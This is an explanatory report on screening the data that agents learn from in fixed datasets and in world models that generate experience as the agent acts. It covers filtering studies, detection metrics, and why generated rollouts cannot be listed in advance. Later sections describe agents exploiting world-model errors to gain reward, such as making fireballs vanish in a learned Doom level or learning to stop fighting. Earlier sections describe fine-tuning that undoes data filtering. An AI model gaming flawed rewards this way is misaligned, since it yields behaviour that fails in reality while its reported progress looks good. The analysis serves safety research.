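# Screening fixed datasets and screening worlds generated while an agent trains

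## How agents train in worlds generated as they act

A world model is a machine-learning model that predicts how an environment will change next, given what has happened so far and the action taken. The environment may be a video game, a kitchen or a laboratory bench. Developers use world models to train agents, which are programs that choose actions to reach a goal, because practice in the real environment can be slow and, with a half-trained robot, dangerous.

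Training material may contain things that a developer does not want an agent to learn from, so developers usually screen it by checking it automatically and then keeping, altering or rejecting each piece. With a fixed dataset, a developer can screen every item before training begins. This is not possible with a world model, because it generates each moment of experience in response to the agent's latest action. Developers can still check the recordings used to build the world model, the prompts that set up a world, the world while it runs, the finished sequence, and the agent after training. These checks differ in how soon they give a result and how much of the experience they cover.

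### Policies, rewards and rollouts

In reinforcement learning, training runs as a loop. The agent receives an observation, such as one frame of a game. The part of the agent called the policy then chooses an action, such as pressing a key or moving the mouse. The environment returns the next observation and a reward, a number that scores progress on the task. A rollout is a sequence of observations, actions and rewards from a starting point to an end. After a batch of rollouts finishes, the training algorithm adjusts the policy to make the actions that led to higher reward more likely, and the next round begins with the adjusted policy.

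Imagination training uses the same loop, but a world model replaces the real environment. Predicting the next frame pixel by pixel is slow, so many world models instead predict a latent state, a compact set of numbers that represents the frame. Another network, the decoder, can turn a latent state back into an image when someone wants to see it.

### Dreamer 4 in three phases

In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) describe such a procedure for Dreamer 4, an agent they built at Google DeepMind. Its task was to obtain diamonds in Minecraft, a game in which players dig up materials and craft them into tools. Getting one takes experienced players about 20 minutes, or some 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions. Dreamer 4 had to learn the task from 2,541 hours of recorded play, which OpenAI had collected from contractors for an earlier agent, VPT. The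 model has 2 billion parameters, with 400 million in a tokenizer that compresses images and 1.6 billion in a dynamics model that makes the predictions.

Pretraining comes first, and it produces the world model. The tokenizer learns to squeeze each frame into a latent state and to rebuild the frame from it, while the training code hides a random share of the image, up to 90%. A frame of about 691,000 colour values shrinks to 8,192 numbers. The dynamics model then learns to predict latent states by removing noise from them. Training mixes each recorded state with noise according to

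z̃ = (1 − τ) · z₀ + τ · z₁

where z₁ is the recorded latent state, z₀ is pure noise and τ, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the recording remains. The network receives the noisy sequence together with the player's actions and has to recover the clean one. To generate a new frame it starts from noise and needs four passes, where a typical diffusion model (the family of image generators that work this way) takes 64 or more.

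Much of the video does not need recorded actions. When Hafner and colleagues supplied the actions for only 100 of the 2,541 hours, the model kept 85% of the benefit of full action data by one measure of image accuracy and all of it by another. They name pretraining on general internet video as a future direction. That would make the source data much harder to screen, since the open web contains far more objectionable material than contractor footage of a single game.

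The second phase, finetuning, turns the world model into an agent. Hafner and colleagues add two small networks, or heads, that read the large model's internal output. The policy head learns to copy the contractors' actions. The reward head learns to predict whether the player has just accomplished one of 20 tasks, such as mining a log or crafting a furnace. Its labels come from events already recorded in the dataset. Both heads depend on the task, but the task does not affect the world model, whose predictions respond only to actions.

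Imagination training is the last phase. Each rollout starts from a stretch of recorded play, and from there the model runs on its own output. The policy head samples an action, the dynamics model samples the next latent state, and so on. The reward head scores every step, and a new value head estimates the reward still to come. Training combines these scores into a return for each step t:

R(t) = r(t) + γ · c(t) · [(1 − λ) · v(t) + λ · R(t+1)]

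Here r is the predicted reward and v is the value estimate, both produced by learned networks rather than supplied by the game. The term c drops to zero when the episode ends, γ is set at 0.997 and discounts later rewards slightly, and λ sets how much weight later steps get relative to the value estimate. The algorithm makes an action more likely if the return matches or beats the value head's estimate and less likely otherwise, regardless of the size of the gap. A penalty keeps the policy close to the version that copied the contractors, and the world model stays frozen.

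This phase doesn't require images, because the dynamics model takes in and produces latent states, and the heads use its output. Hafner and colleagues decoded imagined sequences into images so that readers could inspect what the model had learned, but training would have gone the same way without them. A developer who wants to check the imagined sequences must therefore either decode them into images as an extra step or build a check that works on latent states directly.

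The world model generates 21 frames a second on one H100, an Nvidia data-centre chip, which is just above the 20 at which Minecraft runs. Hafner and colleagues tested the finished agent in the real game over 1,000 hour-long episodes, each starting in a random world with an empty inventory. It obtained diamonds in 0.7% of them, or about seven episodes, while the same agent before imagination training obtained none. Imagination training also raised its success rate for the iron pickaxe, the tool that diamonds require, from 16.9% to 29.0%. It made no real difference for the easiest items (logs went from 99.6% to 99.1%). The gains came on the long, hard tasks, where copying the contractors had not been enough, so a developer can hardly leave the generated experience unchecked on the ground that it adds little to the training.

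### Genie 3 and Genie 4

Dreamer 4's world model covers one game. Google DeepMind's Genie models generate many kinds of worlds from a text description, as video that a person can watch and move through. They are interactive world models, which generate frames one after another in response to a user's or agent's actions. In *Genie 3*, Parker-Holder and Fruchter (2025) announced a model that runs at 24 frames a second in 720p, keeps a world consistent for a few minutes and has a visual memory of about one minute. Each new frame has to take account of the whole trajectory so far, and inaccuracies tend to build up. Users can also type in events while the world runs, such as a change of weather or a new character. In *Project Genie*, a post about a web app built on the model, Google says that Genie 3 generates "the path ahead in real time" as the user moves.

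To test whether agents could use such worlds, Parker-Holder and Fruchter used Genie 3 to generate several for SIMA, Google DeepMind's agent for 3D virtual settings, and gave the agent goals to reach by sending navigation actions. Genie 3 received the actions but not the goals. This tested whether the worlds were compatible with future training but did not train the agent. Its successor, SIMA 2, did learn from its own attempts. The stated limits of Genie 3 include a narrow range of actions, weak simulation of several agents at once, inaccurate real-world places, and text that is often illegible unless the prompt supplies it. Hafner and colleagues had to leave Genie 3 out of their Minecraft comparison because it accepted only camera movements and a single "interact" button. They also judged that video models of this type did not yet capture the physics of object interactions precisely enough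 to train successful agents, and often needed many chips to run one scene in real time.

Genie 4 followed in October 2026. *Genie 4 is now available* (Rivas and Kumar, 2026) announced access for subscribers to Google's AI Ultra plan on 18 November, and *Genie 4 is now available on the Gemini API* (Google, 2026) announced 720p access for developers a day later. The new model adds sound, including speech. It also works with a second model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, which breaks a complicated prompt into steps and follows the scene as it unfolds to keep those steps on track, according to *Google's Genie 4 lets you build worlds that sound and move* (Gangwar, 2026). Google DeepMind's *Genie 4* gives no frame rate. It lists limitations much like those of Genie 3, with one addition relevant to training: details and objects can drift over time, more noticeably in longer sessions, after several complex edits,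 or as the user moves around. Its section on future applications includes teaching new skills to agents such as SIMA, as well as early robotics experiments in which a Gemini model plans a task and passes the steps to Genie 4 as captions.

Sources differ on how long Genie 4 can run. Gangwar wrote that it keeps a scene consistent for up to two minutes, double Genie 3's limit, while Google DeepMind puts continuous interaction at "around a minute". Two minutes is double only if Genie 3's limit is the 60-second cap that 9to5Google reported for sessions in the Project Genie app, because Parker-Holder and Fruchter had already reported a few minutes for the model itself. That cap has since risen to three minutes, according to overfeed.news' *Google DeepMind releases Genie 4 world model to AI Ultra subscribers* (2026), a second-hand summary of Google's announcement. Gangwar's figure may describe how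 long a scene stays consistent, and Google DeepMind's how long the service lets a session last. One minute is the safer number for planning because it comes from the developer, on a page that mentions the November release and so was written at least partly after Gangwar's article.

### Two senses of "offline"

Hafner and colleagues call Dreamer 4 an offline method, which is easy to misread because "offline" has two common meanings. In reinforcement learning, it describes an agent that learns without acting in the real environment. Dreamer 4 fits that definition because it did not interact with the real game until the test. "Offline" also describes work on stored data that nobody is still adding to, and in that sense only pretraining and finetuning are offline. Those stages use a fixed dataset of 2,541 hours, or roughly 183 million frames at 20 frames a second, which is large but possible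 to check.

The experience in imagination training is on-policy, meaning that the current policy produces it. Every update changes which actions the policy head samples, and different actions lead the world model to different states. Hafner and colleagues describe this as on-policy learning inside the world model with "no actual environment interaction". The training is offline, but its data is not fixed. A thorough check of the contractor recordings would have covered the recordings and the opening stretch of each imagined rollout, but missed every state generated after that. Checking all the possible rollouts in advance would not be feasible either, because even one opening can lead to far too many to list.

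### Unwanted content

What a screen should look for depends on how the world model is used. Screens of image and video datasets commonly look for prohibited imagery, such as sexual or graphically violent scenes. A world model trained only on contractors' Minecraft play is much less likely to generate such imagery than a photorealistic model that accepts free text from the public. Google DeepMind reports that it ran internal evaluations for harmful or malicious content before previewing Genie 4, and that the model's guardrails are consistent with its policies for its other models. The company does not describe in that report how the guardrails work.

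Impossible physics in a generated world can look harmless. Hafner and colleagues had a person attempt 16 Minecraft tasks inside several world models. The person completed 14 in Dreamer 4's model but only five in the large version of Oasis, a rival from Decart and Etched. Oasis failed at building tasks because, after the player had placed a few blocks, large structures appeared that nobody had built. An agent rewarded for building walls in that world could learn to place a few blocks and wait for the rest to appear. Dreamer 4's model has milder faults. Inventory items are sometimes unclear or change over time, and the model's memory covers only the last 9.6 seconds. The results in the real game suggest that such errors did not ruin the policy, but it may still have learned some habits that earn reward only in the generated world.

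Tasks and rewards can also be faulty while the world itself behaves properly. Dreamer 4's policy is trained to maximize the output of a learned reward head, so if that head scores a near miss as a success, the policy learns to produce near misses. The world model can also predict success too readily. Half of Hafner and colleagues' training mix consisted of sequences that accomplish a task, and they kept that half out of the world model's prediction training to avoid what they call "optimistic generations". A screen therefore should not simply delete everything unpleasant. An agent needs to encounter falls, fires and wasted effort about as often as they really occur, or it will practise in a world that is easier than the real one.

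These kinds of content also require different evidence to detect. One frame is often enough to recognize a prohibited image. Detecting an impossible event requires comparing the frames before and after it, given the action taken between them. Detecting a wrong reward requires knowing the task as well.

### Coverage, recall and latency

Coverage is the share of an agent's training experience that a check examines. Recall is the share of unwanted items in the examined portion that the check flags. If the check examines a random sample, the share of all unwanted content it catches is, on average, coverage multiplied by recall. Suppose an agent learns from a million generated frames, of which 1,000 are unwanted, and a check with 90% recall examines a random 10% of all the frames. The sample contains about 100 unwanted frames and the check flags about 90 of them, so about 910 reach the agent.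 Even perfect recall would catch only about 10 more, because the other 900 are never examined.

Both figures need a unit, such as rollouts or frames. If rollouts run at 20 frames a second, a check that examines one frame per second of every rollout covers all of the rollouts but only 5% of the frames. That may be enough to catch a scene that stays in view for ten seconds, but it will usually miss an object that changes for an instant. Recall also doesn't account for false alarms, so a check that flags everything has perfect recall but leaves the agent nothing to learn from.

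Latency is the delay between generating content and reaching a verdict on it. Genie 3 generates 24 frames a second, so a verdict that takes half a second arrives 12 frames late, after a person at the screen has already watched them. Training an agent may allow more time. Dreamer 4 calculates returns backward from the end of a rollout, because the return at each step depends on the return at the next, so the policy cannot learn from any part of a rollout until the whole rollout exists. A verdict can still keep the rollout out of training if it arrives before the policy is updated on it, but after that the rollout has already changed the policy.

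## How a fixed dataset is screened before training

Before training on a fixed dataset, the developer screens it, starting with a list of every item, such as documents, images or video clips. A filter that takes little compute runs over the whole list and clears most of it. Anything it cannot clear goes to a stronger model that needs more compute, or to a person, and the developer removes the items that fail. If the rules change, the developer screens the same list again before training begins.

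Screening before training works because the dataset is finite and does not change. A filter can check every item, and its results stay valid because the model will train on the same items. Since the checks run before training, a slow one only adds to the time and computing that screening needs.

Screening every item doesn't guarantee high recall, because the stronger model never examines unwanted items that the first filter clears. Suppose the first filter flags 95% of the unwanted items and the stronger model catches 90% of those. The pipeline's recall is then 0.95 × 0.90, or 85.5%, and no improvement to the stronger model can raise it above 95%. It therefore makes sense to set the first filter to flag too much and use the stronger model to clear the harmless items.

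### Two filters for language-model text

Two studies from 2025 measured such pipelines in detail, both for language models, not world models. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep models from learning facts relevant to biological weapons. As a fairly harmless stand-in for those facts, they used the biology tested by a public benchmark called WMDP-Bio. For the first-stage filter, they had a language model draw up a blocklist of key terms from 24,453 documents on the subject. Documents with two or more of these terms went on to the second stage. A simple text search on ordinary processors cleared the rest, about 91.6% of the pretraining documents.

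For the second stage, O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned a small classifier on 198,184 labelled documents to tell the target knowledge from general biology. The whole filtering run took about a day and a half on 80 H100 chips. The classifier used an estimated 0.83% as much computation as training the model did.

They then trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). For one model, they skipped the classifier and removed everything the blocklist flagged. For another, they used the classifier on the last 50 billion tokens, a stage of training that favours instructive and specialist text. In that stage, the blocklist alone removed 9.36% of documents, while the blocklist and classifier together removed 4.96%, so adding the classifier kept nearly half of the flagged documents in the dataset.

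The filtered models did no better than guessing on the harder version of the benchmark, with no apparent loss of general knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the models on 305 million tokens of text about the subject. They resisted this for up to 10,000 training steps, more than ten times as many as models with safeguards added after training. But they could still use the missing facts when a prompt supplied them. Filtering also seems to do little against general tendencies such as toxicity, judging by models that another team trained on filtered text. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge, which comes from a small share of the documents, but not for tendencies that don't require such knowledge.

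In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025), Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic compared six ways of detecting text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They had no labelled documents, so they used a language model to write some. On these, Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best when it worked from a written set of rules, with an F1 score of 0.96. (F1 combines recall with precision, the share of flagged items that are unwanted.) A much smaller model, fine-tuned for the job, scored 0.94. Sonnet was too expensive to run on the whole corpus, so they used the small model to scan it.

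Chen and colleagues also tried adding Sonnet as a second stage, but a model trained on the resulting data scored slightly higher on harmful knowledge than one trained with no filtering. They suspect this happened because real documents differ from the generated ones on which Sonnet had done well. With the small classifier alone, accuracy on the harmful questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing gives 25%, so the filter removed a third of the model's advantage over guessing. Scores on tests of useful knowledge did not drop significantly.

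Chen and colleagues also read samples of the flagged documents and found that the flags were correct. This measures precision. To estimate recall, someone has to read a sample of the documents the filter passed, which is much more work when unwanted items are rare. If one passed document in 10,000 is unwanted, a reader has to read about 10,000 of them to find each miss.

### Later results on scale, missed items and relearning

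Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, treated medicine as the unwanted subject and compared removing whole documents with removing individual tokens, using models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. After document filtering, their largest model predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with a thirtieth of the computation. After token filtering, it did about as well as an unfiltered model trained with less than a seven-thousandth of the computation. Both methods worked better as the models grew.

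Token filtering has an advantage because unwanted material often appears in documents that are otherwise fine. Rathi and Radford give the example of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model that learned basic French from occasional French sentences on English pages. A model could likewise learn from two unwanted seconds of video if the screen only accepts or rejects whole clips. Rathi and Radford also found that a poor classifier can still be effective, given enough training computation, if the developer lowers its threshold so that it flags more, though this also removes some wanted text. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) instead steers the unwanted knowledge into a designated part of the network so that a developer can remove it later. When some of the labels were wrong, this method removed more of the knowledge than filtering did.

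It is less certain how hard filtering is to undo. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, removed viral proteins from the training data of models that learn from protein sequences instead of words. The effect grew with model size, from 8 million parameters to 3 billion. But fine-tuning on the removed sequences restored the lost performance, at a cost of about $80 for the largest model. The effect was also uneven, which an average would hide. In the largest model, a measure of how well it ranked the effects of mutations fell by 0.342 for retroviruses but by only 0.018 for the family that includes influenza.

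*DETER* (2026) reports even faster relearning in language models. After training on 100,000 tokens of medical text, a filtered model with about a billion parameters predicted such text as well as the unfiltered model. That is about one three-thousandth of the tokens used in O'Brien and colleagues' attack, though their models were larger and their test asked for specific facts. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) reports that rescaling some of a model's internal numbers, without changing its outputs, can change how fast it relearns, so the *Deep Ignorance* models' slow relearning may not be due solely to the missing information. Relearning matters most to developers who release a model for others to fine-tune, which is how many world models reach the people who train robots with them.

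### Filtering the video a world model learns from

Faults in a world model's source video can carry over to a policy trained in that model. In their survey *Towards Safe World Models*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note that a policy trained in imagination can keep biases it learned there, even if it no longer needs the world model once it is in use.

NVIDIA's Cosmos is a family of world models with downloadable weights, which other developers can fine-tune for robots or self-driving cars. According to *Cosmos World Foundation Model Platform for Physical AI* (2025), NVIDIA started with about 20 million hours of video. Its software cut the video into clips of 2 to 60 seconds, breaking at each change of shot, and then filtered them. A vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, wrote a description of each clip. The software then removed near-duplicates, about 30% of the data,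 and packed the rest by resolution, shape and length. This produced about 100 million clips for pretraining.

The filters are meant to improve quality. One removes static or shaky footage, another removes the 15% of clips with the most distorted images, and a third removes clips with text laid over the picture. A fourth sorts clips by type and excludes animation, video-game footage and abstract patterns, which could teach the model unrealistic motion. None of the four screens for harmful content. NVIDIA instead blocks harmful prompts and outputs when the model is in use. Model size may also affect quality filtering and content filtering differently. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) argues that for language models the best quality filter can be no filter. Rathi and Radford, and separately Maiwald and colleagues, found that filters against a particular subject had more effect on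 the larger models they tested.

A developer could still use many of the same tools to look for harm. To build the type filter, NVIDIA had a large vision-language model label some clips, then trained a small classifier on those labels and ran it on every clip. The company also keeps a numerical summary of each clip, which lets staff search the whole dataset by text or by example video. If a rule changed, a developer could use an index like this to find clips that likely break the new rule without processing the videos again.

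Even a large model could process every clip. NVIDIA's captioning model has 13 billion parameters and handles 1.96 clips a second on one H100. At that rate, 100 million clips would take about 14,000 chip-hours, or 14 hours on 1,000 chips. But the model receives only eight frames from each clip, or one every seven or eight seconds in a 60-second clip, so it could easily miss something brief.

Removing footage affects what a world model can generate. Hafner and colleagues split the Minecraft recordings used for Dreamer 4 by region. The Overworld has forests, deserts and oceans, while the Nether is an underworld of lava and red blocks. A model trained only on the Overworld scored poorly when continuing from a Nether frame. They report this in one sentence, without a figure.

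The main experiment restored the video of the Nether and of a third region, the End, but withheld the players' actions there. The model kept 76% of the benefit of full action data by one measure of image accuracy and 80% by another. So a developer who wants to keep a region out of a world model has to remove the footage, because removing only the players' actions leaves most of the model's ability to simulate that region.

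The Nether is an easy case, though, because it is a whole region with its own look, and a developer can separate it cleanly from the rest of the game. A poor score also means only that the generated video did not match real footage. A distorted lava field may still be unwanted, and an agent would still learn from it. Much unwanted content is harder to isolate because it consists of ordinary things in a new arrangement. Clips of kitchens, knives and people falling over might each pass a screen, but a model trained on all of them could combine them in one scene.

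In *DreamGen*, Jang, Ye and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a video model that had already learned broadly from internet video, using 2,884 recordings of a humanoid robot picking things up and putting them down. Given a starting image and a written instruction, the model then generated videos of the same robot performing behaviours absent from those recordings, such as pouring water, ironing a shirt and hitting a tambourine. Robot policies trained on such videos had an average success rate of 43.2% on 14 new behaviours, against 11.2% for a policy trained on the recordings alone.

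A screen of those 2,884 recordings would have found only picking and placing. The model had probably learned what pouring looks like from internet video and combined that with what it had learned about the robot. This is good evidence that a screen has to cover the pretraining video as well as the fine-tuning set. It is weaker evidence about a model whose training data had all passed a screen. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists as an open question whether unsafe capabilities can emerge from harmless data that has passed a filter. If O'Brien and colleagues are right about facts and tendencies, filtering should work better against a distinctive place or object than against something like violence, which a model can assemble from common parts.

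### Generating a dataset and freezing it

A world model can also produce a fixed dataset. Jang and colleagues fine-tune a video world model, generate videos with it, use another network to infer the robot's actions from each video, and train the policy on the results. In one case they generated 240,000 samples over 54 hours on 1,500 chips. The policy does not learn from a sample while it is being generated, so a developer could infer the actions and then screen the whole set before training the policy, as with a set of recordings.

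The four steps do not include such a screen. Jang and colleagues use vision-language models as judges, but to compare video models on a benchmark. One judge decides whether a video shows the robot carrying out its instruction, and its scores agree closely with people's (average correlation above 0.9). Jang and colleagues warn that these judges are sometimes wrong, especially about physical realism.

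Other robot-learning projects do filter what they generate. In *Ctrl-World* (2025), the world model generated 400 rollouts for each task, and people kept the 25 to 50 they judged successful. Fine-tuning on those raised a policy's success rate on unfamiliar instructions and objects from 38.7% to 83.4%. *VLAW* (2026) instead uses a learned reward model to select rollouts. It can review many more than people can, but it may miss the same things the world model gets wrong. Discarding around 90% of the data, as *Ctrl-World* does, would waste a lot of work if people had recorded it, but a developer can generate more rollouts. The amount of data still matters, since halving the number of generated rollouts from 500 to 250 in *VLAW* made the policy noticeably worse.

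A judge that only watches the video can miss errors that a physical test would catch, because contact that looks right in a flat image can be impossible in three dimensions. In *Grounded-Dreamer*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) replay the actions from each generated video in a conventional physics simulator set up with the same objects in the same positions. They keep the rollout only if the task also succeeds there. In one example, the world model showed the task succeeding even though the gripper was in the wrong place, while the simulator showed it failing.

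The tests used a real robot arm on seven tasks, with 20 attempts at each. One type of policy succeeded 55% of the time on average when trained on the generated rollouts that passed the filter, and 64% when trained on human demonstrations. With unfamiliar surroundings or objects, training on the generated rollouts worked better, at 49% against 16%. The generated data had more varied lighting and backgrounds, so these comparisons do not show how much the filter contributed. The method needs a simulator that can reproduce the scene, which is realistic for a tabletop but much less so for the varied worlds that Genie generates from text.

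All three projects select successful rollouts, but a successful rollout can still contain a prohibited image. Once the dataset is frozen, a developer can run a second screen for prohibited images.

The drawback is that a frozen dataset no longer follows the agent's behaviour. Suppose a robot learns from 50 successful rollouts in which the gripper always approaches a cup from the left. If the new policy drifts to the right, none of the 50 shows how to recover. A live world model would generate that situation as soon as the policy reached it. According to *WoVR+* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), methods that reuse older experience usually need less data but often become unstable as the policy moves away from what the data covers, whereas learning from fresh experience is more stable but takes far more interaction.

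It is hard to say how much worse a policy performs when its training data is frozen. Dreamer 4 obtained diamonds only after imagination training, which also made it reach intermediate items sooner. But this compares copying human recordings with reinforcement learning on fresh rollouts, so the training method and the data both differ. A cleaner test would train two policies by the same method with the same world model, one on frozen rollouts and one on fresh ones. The effect may also vary between policies, since *DexTouch-WM* (2026) found that generated rollouts closely resembling real ones helped some policies and tasks more than others.

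Developers can recover some of what freezing loses by working in rounds. They generate a batch with the current policy, freeze it, screen it, train on it and repeat. The world model may also need updating, because its predictions become less reliable when the policy acts in ways that the model's training data did not cover. Zhou and colleagues build on a method that handles this by pausing, running the improved policy on the real robot and fine-tuning the world model on the new recordings. Those recordings are another fixed dataset, which developers can screen before the fine-tuning. Shorter rounds keep the data closer to the current policy, but training has to stop for screening more often.

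## Why worlds that respond to actions cannot be listed in advance

A developer can freeze a batch of rollouts and screen all of them, but only after the world model has generated them. To list them earlier, the developer would have to know which actions the policy will choose and what the world model will generate in response. Neither is certain, so the developer can at most assign a probability to each possible rollout in advance.

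### The probability of a rollout

That probability is a product, with two factors for every time step:

P(rollout) = p(s₀) · ∏ₜ π(aₜ | sₜ) · W(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ)

Here sₜ is the state at step t, meaning everything the policy and the world model take as input, including recent frames. The probability that training starts from the opening state s₀ is p(s₀). The policy chooses action aₜ in state sₜ with probability π(aₜ | sₜ), and the world model then generates the next state with probability W(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ). The symbol ∏ₜ multiplies these two probabilities together over all steps. Rewards do not appear because a separate network calculates them from the states.

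Dreamer 4 starts each rollout from recorded play, so a developer can check those openings in advance. The actions after that vary because the policy samples them, and the same situation can lead to different key presses.

The world model's replies vary too. Dreamer 4 builds each new latent state from fresh random noise, so the same opening and actions can lead to different frames. Similarly, according to Google's *Get started with Project Genie*, users can revisit a world by regenerating it from the same prompts, but this "can generate different results". Saving the random numbers and actions makes it possible to replay a rollout, but only after it has happened.

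The policy π also changes with every update, while Dreamer 4's world model W stays frozen during imagination training. Small changes to π compound over a rollout. Suppose an update makes each action in a particular minute-long rollout 1% more likely. At 20 actions a second, the rollout contains 1,200 actions, so it becomes 1.01¹²⁰⁰, or about 150,000, times as likely. It may still be very rare, because it was one of an enormous number of possible rollouts. But if the update makes a habit more likely, such as walking toward lava, many rollouts that share the habit become more likely together.

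### Too many rollouts to list

Hafner and colleagues represent Minecraft's controls as 23 keys, each pressed or not, and 121 classes of mouse movement. That allows 2²³ × 121, or about 1.0 billion, combinations per frame. At 20 frames per second, the number of possible sequences in one second of play has 181 digits.

Even much simpler controls allow too many action sequences to list. An agent that chooses between two actions once a second for 60 seconds has 2⁶⁰, or about 1.15 × 10¹⁸, possible sequences. If a million chips each generated a world in real time, they would need about 2.2 million years to generate them all, or 73,000 years if they generated each shared beginning only once. Both estimates include only one response to each action, but the world model could generate many.

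These counts overstate the problem in one respect. Most combinations of 23 keys make no sense, many sequences lead to nearly the same scene, and a trained policy is very unlikely to produce most of them. It is more useful to estimate what the current policy will probably reach, which a developer can do by sampling rollouts. If one rollout in 1,000 contains a certain kind of unwanted content, the probability that a sample of 3,000 includes at least one such rollout is 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 95%, however many rollouts are possible. But the estimate holds only for the policy that produced the sample, so the old sample will not show whether later updates have raised the rate to, say, one in 20.

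### How training finds the world model's errors

Policy updates change these probabilities in favour of actions with a high predicted return, and sometimes the prediction is high only because the world model is wrong. Such errors are most likely in situations that were rare or absent in the recordings used to train the model. A screen of those recordings had little or no chance to examine these situations, so training can lead an agent toward experience that nobody has checked. *RENEW* (2026) makes the strong claim that a policy planning in a model trained on a fixed dataset will find and exploit the model's unreliable transitions.

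Training rewards a policy for seeking out model errors that make a task look easier than it is, but not errors that make it look harder. Wang and colleagues warn that optimization can favour actions whose outcomes the model predicts too optimistically. *MiraBench* (2026), a test of robotic world models, includes an example of an overly optimistic prediction. In the original recording, a robot failed to lift a milk carton. The video model generated a successful lift with no visible flaws, even though its instruction stated that the lift fails. It had probably learned mostly from successful attempts.

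Even a policy with little training can encounter a world model's errors. *GroundedDream* (2026) compared success rates in several world models with those in a conventional simulator. Two of the models, including Ctrl-World, consistently overestimated success, especially for weaker policies. Training mainly on successful demonstrations gives a world model few examples of what happens when a weak policy departs from them.

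Researchers knew of the problem by 2018, when two of them trained an agent to dodge fireballs in a learned copy of a level from the shooting game Doom. The agent discovered ways of moving that kept the monsters from firing or made fireballs vanish as they formed. With very little randomness in the generated game, the agent survived an average of 2,086 of a possible 2,100 time steps. In the real game it lasted 193, slightly less than an agent acting at random. More randomness made the flaws harder to exploit, and at the best setting the agent averaged 918 steps in the generated game and 1,092 in the real one. A screen for violent images would not have flagged the least random version, because the monsters in it never fired.

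### Exploitation that does not show inside the world model

In *Learning in Dreams, Winning in Reality*, Kieto (2026) studied the same problem in a much larger game, in which two teams of five heroes fight over towers. The world model tracked 206 units as numbers, without images, and the policy trained on imagined episodes of 1,400 time steps. Kieto used the real game only to test the policy and to collect recordings for retraining the world model.

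In early runs, the policy repeatedly improved until it won about 30 of 60 real test games, then fell to between zero and eight wins within four to six updates. None of the quantities Kieto measured inside the world model, including reward, deaths and the randomness of the policy's choices, tracked this collapse. Their correlations with real wins were no stronger than 0.37 in either direction. In the real game, kills and deaths fell along with wins (correlations of 0.84 and 0.82), which showed that the policy was learning to stop fighting. The world model gave too much reward for safe ways of gaining experience points, and a penalty for dying strengthened the incentive to avoid fights.

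Kieto also tested the world model on different sets of games. The model predicted about the right number of tower falls on the recordings it had learned from, but 1.79 times as many as occurred on the final policy's own games, an error in the policy's favour. Retraining the model on the policy's newest games reduced the ratio to 1.16. To measure the effect of retraining, Kieto froze both versions of the model and trained the same starting policy in each. The policy won 49.0% of real games after training in the old version and 58.2% after training in the new one. A second remedy, a penalty for straying from the policy that had done best in real games, stopped the collapses.

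These results come from one game against one opponent, and the policy won only when it played one of the two sides. Still, they are evidence against using figures from inside the world model, such as predicted reward, to show that training is going well. They also show that a world model can pass a test on its own recordings and still be badly wrong about the situations a new policy reaches.

Robot experiments support this. In *WoVR*, Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested the forerunner of WoVR+ on simulated tasks. The policy's success rate could keep rising inside the world model while lagging behind in the test environment, until they updated the model with recordings of the improved policy. With a world model trained on 1,500 recordings of the original policy, the final success rate was 75.8%. Adding another 1,000 recordings of that policy raised it to only 77.5%. Adding 1,000 recordings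 of the improved policy instead, which covered situations that policy had reached, raised it to 82.5%.

### Can a better model remove the problem?

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) approaches the question mathematically. It calls a world model exploitable if there are two policies, π and π′, that reality and the model rank in opposite orders:

J_real(π) > J_real(π′) and J_model(π′) > J_model(π)

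The paper proves that exploitation is essentially unavoidable on large sets of policies. Some pair of policies will have expected returns, J, that rank one way in the model and the opposite way in reality, unless the model ranks every policy as reality does or one of the two treats all policies as equally good. The proof does not mean that training will find such a pair, or that the loss will be large if it does. The paper also derives a "safe horizon", a rollout length within which a looser guarantee against exploitation holds. This is one reason for keeping rollouts short or stopping them where the model is unreliable.

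Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026), in *On Training in Imagination*, put a limit on the gap between imagined and real return, for worlds without randomness:

gap ≤ ε_rew / (1 − γ) + C · ε_dyn

ε_rew and ε_dyn are the largest reward and prediction errors at any single step, and γ is the discount on later rewards. C depends on how sharply the world, the reward and the policy respond to small changes. With Dreamer 4's γ of 0.997, the first term is about 333 times the reward error, so a reward model that is off by 0.01 at every step could make the return wrong by more than 3. Random errors in the reward largely average out over many rollouts, but generating more experience will not correct a systematic error.

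In Timor and colleagues' tests, the limit was typically about 65 times the actual gap, so it is a poor forecast. It is more useful for showing what must be measured. Both errors are worst cases over every state and action, but a test on recordings measures errors only in the recorded situations.

Training steers a policy toward only some kinds of unwanted content. Updates favour whatever the reward model scores highly, so they steer the policy toward impossible physics that makes a task easier, or toward a near miss that counts as a success. They don't steer it toward a prohibited image unless that image is on the way to a reward. An agent can still come across prohibited images as it moves into new parts of a world, so image screening also has to keep up with the policy as it changes.

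### Why a classifier can become less accurate during training

A developer who tests a classifier on early rollouts learns how well it works on what the early policy encountered. Suppose it catches 95% of unwanted frames in daylight and 50% in the dark. If 90% of the unwanted frames in the early rollouts are in daylight, its recall is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.5, or 90.5%. Then the policy learns to dig for diamonds underground, and 80% of the unwanted frames are now in the dark. Recall drops to 0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.5, or 59%, although the classifier has not changed.

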